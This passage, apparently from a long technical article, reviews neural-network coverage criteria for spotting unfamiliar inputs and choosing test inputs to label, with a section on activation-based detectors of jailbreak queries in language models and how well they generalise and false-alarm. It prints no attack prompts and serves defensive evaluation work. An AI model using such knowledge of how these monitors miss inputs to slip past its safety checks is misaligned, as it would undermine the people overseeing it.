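3. It looks up how common the new image's state was in training, and gives the neuron a score of min(density, r) / r, where r is the density that counts as full coverage.
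4. It averages the scores over the neurons in each layer, adds up the layers, and flags the image if the total is low.

With r = 1, a state with a training density of 2 gets a score of 1, and a state with a density of 0.3 gets a score of 0.3. Unlike boundary coverage, NAC therefore also detects states that fall in a gap within the training range.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks. For the CIFAR networks, the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For the ImageNet networks, the images were plants and animals, textures and a varied collection of other photographs.

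| Network's training data | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 95.3% | 22.5% |

The detector missed more than a fifth of the unfamiliar images on ImageNet, despite an AUROC of 95%. The averages also include a weak result. For the CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC on photographs of places was only 73.1%, while a rival method, RMDS, reached 83.4%.

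NAC had the best average of the 22 methods in the comparison on all three benchmarks. Its ImageNet average combines results from two networks. With ResNet-50 alone, an existing method called ASH was ahead on two of the three sets of unfamiliar images and averaged 95.7%, slightly more than NAC's 95.3%. ASH alters the network's activations, which somewhat reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images. On the other network, a vision transformer, ASH did no better than guessing. These figures are from 2023, so they don't show which detector is best today.

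It is also unclear how much of NAC's success comes from coverage. When Liu and colleagues left out the gradient and used plain activations from the last group of layers, the share of unfamiliar plants and animals that the detector missed rose from 16.6% to 35.7%. The gradient depends partly on the network's confidence, which is a well-known sign of unfamiliar inputs. NAC's performance also depends on its settings. In a CIFAR-10 test that used only the last group of layers, making the S-shaped function ten times steeper than the best value tried lowered the AUROC from 93.2% to 54.7%.

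### Language models

Large language models have too many neurons, and far too much training data, for many of the older coverage criteria to be computed. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which of the main criteria could still be computed.

| Criterion | Feasible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns | Yes | They need no training data |
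| TensorFuzz coverage, which counts clusters of similar activations | Yes | It needs no training data |
| NLC | Yes | Feasible if the engineer skips the optional pass over the training data |
| K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | No | Finding each neuron's range would take a pass over all the training data |
| Surprise coverage | No | It would need the activations for all the training data |
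| Criteria based on paths or causes | No | Researchers designed them for small networks |

Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, but a smaller reference set can make some of the "infeasible" criteria practical. Ren and colleagues computed k-multisection and boundary coverage for Llama-2, apparently by taking the activation ranges from the training data for one task at a time, such as sorting news stories.

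Zhou and colleagues then compared ordinary queries with jailbreak queries, which people write to get a model to produce harmful content it is supposed to refuse. They used four models, all small by current standards, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each test set began with 1,500 ordinary queries, and they either added 500 more queries or replaced 500 of the ordinary ones. They measured coverage at the query's last token (a word or part of a word), before the model had written anything. These are the average changes in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

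| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreak queries added | 500 ordinary queries replaced with jailbreak queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | +7.5% | +17.4% | +5.6% |
| Top-1 patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | +24.1% | +45.9% | +15.9% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +44.0% | +41.0% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the size of the set stays the same. Jailbreak queries activated neurons that ordinary queries had not, at least in the attention layers. In the other main type of layer, which processes each token separately, the same replacement barely changed neuron coverage (−0.5% on average). The NLC figure is an average of results that range from 4.8% for Llama-2 to 101.2% for the smallest model.

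The difference doesn't necessarily come from harmful behaviour. Neuron coverage also rose in the two models that had no safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the jailbreak queries could be part of the reason. Harmless queries with equally strange formats might have the same effect, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test any.

The same problem affects the attempt to sort individual queries by how much coverage each one adds. The threshold was the average increase in coverage from a paraphrase of a query already in the test set. For Llama-2, 97.8% of jailbreak queries were above it and 83.4% of paraphrases were below it. But paraphrases are an easy comparison because they repeat what the set already contains. A new, ordinary question could also exceed the threshold.

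Zhou and colleagues' main detector counts the active neurons in each attention layer for every query, which gives 12 numbers for the smallest model and 32 for Llama-2. They trained a small neural network to tell ordinary queries from jailbreak queries by these counts, using 2,500 examples of each. The detector's accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six sets of test queries. The best of the rival detectors averaged between 48% and 77%, depending on the model.

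The detector is a classifier trained on activation counts. Its accuracy doesn't show that jailbreak queries raise the coverage of a test set, or that a rise in coverage would reveal them. The counts don't record which neurons were active, so a query that activated a hundred neurons for the first time would look the same as one that activated a hundred already covered. The researchers also labelled the queries by source, so the detector learned to recognise jailbreak attempts, whether or not the model produced anything harmful.

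It generalised to kinds of attack that were not in its training data, catching between 77% and 100% of them. It was less reliable on unfamiliar harmless questions. It wrongly flagged 3.0% to 5.4% of new queries from the same source as its ordinary training examples, depending on the model, but 4.5% to 17.9% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions.

Ren and colleagues controlled better for novelty, though they studied ordinary errors rather than jailbreaks. They started with 5,000 texts that each model classified correctly, and added either 5,000 noisy copies that left the model's answers unchanged or 5,000 attacked copies that changed them. In models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the noisy copies and 22.1 points with the attacked copies. Across the criteria as a whole, they found that errors added only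 0.32 points more coverage than noise. Many of these small differences were statistically significant, but they would be useless for flagging a single text, since a harmless typo would raise coverage by almost the same amount as a damaging one.

The criteria were much better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model, a set of 5,000 different texts had the highest coverage, a large set of noisy copies of a few texts came second, and a smaller set of such copies came third. In 30 of 33, a set with two classes had higher coverage than a set of the same size with one. Coverage therefore increases with novelty in language models, much as it does in image classifiers.

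One response is to stop treating all neurons alike. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that any change in meaning will alter some activations, so criteria based on single neurons inevitably respond to harmless prompts. They instead run a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the internal states vary. For a new prompt with internal state h, the activation of direction j is:

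activation = vⱼ · (h − μ)

Here vⱼ is the direction and μ is the average state over the calibration set. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the average is (1, 1) and the new state is (4, 5), the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Coverage depends on which directions and combinations of directions a set of prompts activates.

Wei and colleagues report that this coverage, unlike neuron-level criteria, rises for varied jailbreak prompts but hardly responds to paraphrases or harmless prompts. That makes it a better measure of whether a safety test covers many kinds of harmful request. But it has the tester's idea of harm built in, so it depends on what the calibration set contains. It also measures the prompts rather than whether the model's answers were harmful.

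*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) identifies which of a prompt's requirements a set of tests checks, without using neuron counts. Suppose the prompt describes the billing program and says that parties of more than ten pay a service charge. The method measures how unexpected a test is to a language model, then increases the model's attention to that requirement and measures again. If the test is now less unexpected, it counts as covering the requirement. This is closer to the original purpose of code coverage, which is to find what nobody has tested, and it does not flag particular answers as wrong.

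### How many alarms are right

When bad inputs are rare, most alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and that 1% of inputs are bad. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad inputs | 95 | 5 |
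| 9,900 good inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the detector's 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16%. If 10% of inputs were bad, about 68% of alarms would be correct. The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it compares bad inputs with good ones regardless of how common each is.

The real detectors would often do worse. On pictures of clothes, the single-range monitor rejected 11% of safe images. If 1% of images were bad and it caught 85% of them, only about 7% of its alarms would be right. The jailbreak detector for Llama-2 caught 97% of the new queries from its main source of attacks but wrongly flagged 8.6% of the TruthfulQA questions. If 1% of queries were jailbreaks and the rest resembled TruthfulQA, about 10% of its alarms would be right.

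Whether these false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. Having a person check 590 flagged inputs to find 95 of the 100 bad ones is much better than having them check all 10,000. But if each alarm makes a car brake, about five in six stops will be unnecessary. If 1% of inputs are bad and a detector catches 95% of them, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1% of good inputs if half its alarms are to be right.

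### Familiar errors and unfamiliar correct answers

False alarms are hard to avoid because much of what is new to a network is harmless. A monitor that compares activations with those from trusted data will tend to flag inputs from a new camera or season, or a question asked in an unusual way, even if the network handles them well. Adding such inputs to the trusted set would reduce false alarms, but someone would first have to check the network's answers.

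A detector that works well against known attacks may work less well against an attacker who knows about the detector. Rossolini and colleagues found that their own monitor caught fewer attacks in that situation.

The biggest gap in this evidence is on natural errors. Unusual activations may help flag them. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise, the networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones. A frog that the network labels a ship may well produce activations that are unusual for a ship. But Kim, Feldt and Yoo didn't report an AUROC for natural errors, so it is hard to tell how many a surprise threshold would catch.

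Some misclassified inputs will produce activations that closely resemble those from the training data. The cat that the four-neuron network mistakes for a truck has lower surprise scores than tests 1, 2 and 3, even if the network labels all three correctly. An engineer who checked the most surprising photographs first would therefore check the cat last.

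## Experiments that use coverage to choose which inputs to label

If an engineer can label only a thousand of a million photographs, a selection method is useful when the chosen thousand contain many more of the network's errors than a random thousand would. Most of the chosen photographs can be false alarms, since each one wastes only one label. Running the network on all the photographs takes little effort compared with labelling them. According to *DeepGini*, labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

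### Ranking inputs by coverage

Software engineers already had two ways of ranking tests by coverage. The total method ranks inputs by the coverage each achieves alone. The additional method starts with the input that covers the most targets, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most of those remaining.

Suppose the engineer is choosing among tests 1, 2 and 3 and the photograph of a cat that the four-neuron network mistakes for a truck. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 2, test 3 covers two neurons and the others cover three each, so the total method ranks test 3 last and ties the other three. If the additional method starts with test 1, each remaining photograph would add only neuron A. Coverage therefore reaches 100% after the second pick, and the method can't rank the two photographs that are left.

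The same thing happens in real networks. When *DeepGini* applied the additional method to LeNet-5 with a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 test digits were enough to reach the maximum coverage of the whole set. The program then had to use the total method for the other 9,978. K-multisection coverage takes much longer to reach its maximum because it has more targets, but ranking the same digits with it took about nine and a half hours. Engineers can avoid the problem by sorting inputs directly by their surprise scores and labelling the most surprising first.

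### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

The main rival to coverage ignores the inside of the network. Most classifiers use a function called softmax to turn their final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An even spread of probabilities suggests that the network is unsure, and DeepGini measures this as

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ over classes of p²

where p is the probability that the network gives to a class. For a network with two classes:

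- cat 0.9, truck 0.1: 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18
- cat 0.5, truck 0.5: 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50

The engineer labels the highest-scoring inputs first. A simpler score is one minus the highest class probability. With only two classes, the two scores always rank the inputs in the same order, because the highest probability determines the other probability.

If the four-neuron network applied softmax to C and D, the uncertainty scores would be 0.39 for test 1, 0.17 for the misclassified cat, 0.14 for test 2 and 0.06 for test 3. Ranking by uncertainty would therefore put the cat second, whereas ranking by surprise puts it last. An engineer who used uncertainty and could label only one input would still miss the cat, because the network is about 91% sure of its wrong answer, and confident errors like this are the method's main weakness. The method also doesn't work for a network that outputs a single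 steering angle, since there are no class probabilities to compare.

### Fifteen methods on thirty test sets

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested 15 selection methods, including random choice, on 13 networks that read digits, steer cars, detect malicious Android apps or judge whether a film review is positive. Images had been used in 23 of the 26 earlier papers they surveyed.

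Thirteen of the 30 test sets contained only ordinary inputs. The other 17 had one of five kinds of shift:

- **Corrupted:** inputs with blur, noise, typing errors or similar damage.
- **Adversarial:** inputs altered by an attack. One attack on the reviews replaced words with "banana".
- **Temporal:** apps from later years than the training data.
- **Natural:** inputs from a different collection, such as customer reviews in place of film reviews.
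- **Label:** the usual inputs in unusual proportions, such as 80% malicious apps.

Except in the sets with label shift, half the inputs in each test set were ordinary. Each method chose inputs under four budgets (50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs). Ten methods worked on all 30 test sets and five worked only on the 22 that involved classifiers, which makes 1,640 combinations of method, budget and test set.

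The first measure of success was the number of errors among the chosen inputs, averaged over the four budgets. The average budget was 125, so that was the highest possible score. For driving networks, the team also averaged over 11 definitions of an error, from any deviation at all to one of more than 25 degrees. Under the strictest definition almost every angle is wrong, so even an excellent driving network would score about 11 out of 125.

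### The same method, opposite results

These are the average numbers of errors found in the four adversarial test sets that also contained ordinary inputs.

| Method | Digits | Android apps | Film reviews | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 61.25 | 11.0 | 39.0 | 56.43 |
| Neuron coverage | 1.75 | 65.75 | 0 | 121.98 |
| K-multisection coverage | 15.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 100.48 |
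| DeepGini | 118.25 | 39.75 | 63.75 | – |
| Distance-based surprise | 125 | 124 | 120.5 | – |

Selecting inputs by neuron coverage found more than twice as many errors as random selection on driving images, but almost none on digits. The network misclassifies 1.32% of ordinary digits, so 125 of them should contain about 1.65 errors, almost exactly the number found using neuron coverage. The other half of the test set consisted of attacked digits, and the network misclassified nearly all of them. Selection by neuron coverage must therefore have chosen almost only ordinary digits.

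Attacked digits evidently activated fewer neurons than ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs, where adversarial sets had lower neuron coverage than the ordinary set. One possible reason is that activations are rescaled within each layer. If an attack makes one neuron extremely active, the scaled activations of the others in its layer fall, and fewer of them pass the threshold.

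A driving network, by contrast, calculates its steering angle directly from its activations, so an image that produces very large activations may well produce an extreme angle. Because most of the correct angles in this dataset are near zero, an extreme angle is usually a large error.

A rough calculation supports this. The same network made about 27 errors on 125 random ordinary images, so about 43 of the 56 errors in the random mixture must have come from attacked images. At that rate, the network would make about 86 errors on 125 randomly chosen attacked images. Selecting images by neuron coverage found 122 errors, so it apparently favoured the attacked images on which the network steered worst.

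The error counts for apps and reviews don't match the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for those two sets. If accuracy on the adversarial apps were 57.28%, random choice would have found about 53 errors, not 11. If accuracy on the reviews were 42.89%, it would have found about 71, not 39. The listed accuracies are probably wrong, because random choice estimated the true accuracy to within about two points in both cases.

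Zhang and colleagues conclude that the type of shift makes little difference to how the methods rank, and their results mostly support this. The kind of data, however, made a very large difference to how well neuron coverage worked. Choosing inputs by neuron coverage found more errors than random choice on all seven sets of apps and on seven of the eight driving sets. It found fewer on all eight sets of film reviews, and on digits it found more on three sets and fewer on four. An engineer who relied only on the driving results would have been wrong to recommend neuron coverage for film reviews.

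### Many errors or many faults

The team's second measure was the number of distinct faults, with each cluster of similar errors counted as one fault, as in the work of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. The team checked the clusters by retraining. Accuracy on held-out errors from the same cluster rose by an average of 67 to 87 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

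The method that finds the most errors doesn't always find the most faults. On the adversarial digits, the 125 inputs with the highest distance-based surprise were all errors, but they came from only 6.75 clusters on average, evidently because the most surprising digits were much alike. Random choice found half as many errors, but from 11.25 clusters, and DeepGini found 118.25 errors from 16.5 clusters.

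A few of the cluster counts are impossible, so they should be treated with some caution. On one set of ordinary apps, random choice averages 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters, although every cluster must contain at least one error. One method has a negative count on the corrupted driving images. The counts for two sets of reviews, one corrupted and one of customer reviews, are identical for all 15 methods, which looks like a copying mistake. The error counts show no such problems, so they are the better guide.

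### Estimating accuracy and retraining

An engineer may also want to use the labels to estimate the network's accuracy, but a method that is good at finding errors makes this estimate too low. On the adversarial digits, distance-based surprise would give an estimate of zero when the true accuracy was 50%. Over the 22 classifier sets, its estimates were wrong by an average of 73 percentage points, and DeepGini's by 36.

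Random choice gave the most accurate estimates for classifiers, with an average error of 1.97 points. Two methods that choose varied inputs, geometric diversity and the standard deviation of image features, came close. Zhang and colleagues also tested four methods that other researchers had designed for estimating accuracy, and none beat random choice. On driving networks, neuron coverage gave the worst estimates, with an average error of 20 points.

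For the third aim, the team retrained each network with the chosen inputs and measured the change in accuracy on the rest of the test set.

| Method | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise | +4.46 |
| Neuron coverage | +4.39 |
| K-multisection coverage | +4.29 |
| Random choice | +4.04 |
| DeepGini (classifiers only) | +3.59 |
| Distance-based surprise (classifiers only) | −0.28 |

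Coverage beat random choice by only about a third of a point here, and the rankings changed a lot with the budget. The method that found the most errors made the classifiers slightly worse on average. Much of this loss came from the Android apps. On the 2019 apps, retraining on the most surprising ones lowered accuracy by 28 points. For apps, the team retrained on the chosen inputs without the original training data, so the network learned from at most 200 very atypical examples.

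Most of the improvement in the averages comes from adversarial sets, and it may have little to do with which inputs the engineer picks. On the adversarial digits, k-multisection coverage found only 15 errors and retraining raised accuracy by 37.4 points, while random choice found four times as many errors and raised it by 38.3 points. Adversarial inputs are altered to fool a network with particular weights, so retraining on almost anything could stop many of the old attacks from working. Retraining on ordinary digits and then making new attacks on the retrained network would test this explanation.

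### Do earlier comparisons agree?

In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty with surprise on ordinary photographs and pictures of clothes. The highest class probability had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.49 with whether the network was right, while the correlations for both surprise scores were within 0.07 of zero. In a larger version of the study, with five networks, they report that uncertainty was three times as strong as surprise at identifying misclassified inputs and also outperformed the coverage criteria.

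*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) repeated the DeepGini experiments more carefully, training each network 100 times. It also replaced the adversarial images with corrupted ones. Many adversarial attacks stop as soon as a wrong class scores slightly higher than the others, so the network has low confidence in its answer and DeepGini can find the error unusually easily.

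They scored each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If a ranking of n inputs contains k errors at positions o₁ to o_k, then:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

With ten inputs and errors in first and fourth place, this is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. A random order gives about 50%. These are the results on ordinary test sets.

| Ranking by | Digits | Clothes | Photographs | Film reviews |
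|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75, total method) | 38.6% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Boundary coverage (total method) | 54.0% | 38.7% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| One minus the highest probability | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |

In practice, the simplest uncertainty score did just as well as DeepGini's formula. The results also match Zhang and colleagues' finding that neuron coverage does worse than random choice on film reviews. Reversing a ranking with an APFD of 26.5% gives an APFD of 73.5%, the same as DeepGini's. On reviews, a high number of active neurons therefore seems to be mostly a sign of confidence. For example, a review full of words like "superb" may activate many neurons and produce a confident prediction.

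Results for distance-based surprise conflict. It ranked below DeepGini on all eight of Weiss and Tonella's test sets, but in Zhang and colleagues' newer experiments it found an average of 105 errors on classifiers, compared with 59 for DeepGini. Part of the difference could arise because Weiss and Tonella used APFD, which scores a whole ranking, while Zhang and colleagues counted errors in at most the first 200 inputs.

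That probably doesn't explain the results on reviews. For two of the networks, 123 and 124 of the 125 most surprising ordinary reviews were errors. Since a review can only be classified as positive or negative, reversing the networks' answers on these reviews would make nearly all of them correct. It would be remarkable if a network contained such good information about its mistakes and its answers didn't reflect it. With DeepGini, between 48% and 55% of the selected ordinary reviews were errors, which is about what one would expect when a network gives the two answers nearly equal probability.

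One possible cause is that the program compared each review with training reviews of its correct class instead of the class the network chose. The score would then depend on the label that the engineer is trying not to pay for. This is only a guess, and the results on ordinary digits, where surprise found between 45 and 79 errors, don't look similarly suspicious. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check. Until then, Weiss and Tonella's ranking is safer to rely on because they ran 100 repetitions. The near-zero correlations that Ma, Papadakis and colleagues reported for surprise look too pessimistic compared with that ranking.

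The two larger studies mostly agree on retraining. Weiss and Tonella found that the selection method rarely changed accuracy by more than about one point compared with random selection, and that coverage sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Spending a labelling budget

For a classifier, the evidence favours first labelling the inputs whose highest predicted class probability is lowest. This score takes very little computation and has no settings to tune, and coverage has yet to beat it consistently. It could work less well on data unlike the usual benchmarks. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had tested promising selection methods only in simple scenarios. If the network is often unsure about inputs it classifies correctly, much of the labelling budget will go to those inputs.

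Before paying for new labels, engineers can test a ranking on the labelled data they usually have left over from development. If the known errors don't come near the top, the ranking is unlikely to be worth using. This check matters most for neuron coverage, which can rank errors last. It also matters for driving networks, which don't produce class probabilities. Neuron coverage did well on these networks, but in tests with only two collections of road images.

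Some of the budget should go on randomly chosen inputs. If the network correctly classifies 180 of 200 random photographs, its accuracy on the whole collection is probably between 86% and 94%. The engineer can use the other 800 labels on the inputs the network is least sure about, but should leave those out of the accuracy estimate. The random photographs may also reveal confident errors, which an uncertainty ranking puts at the bottom.
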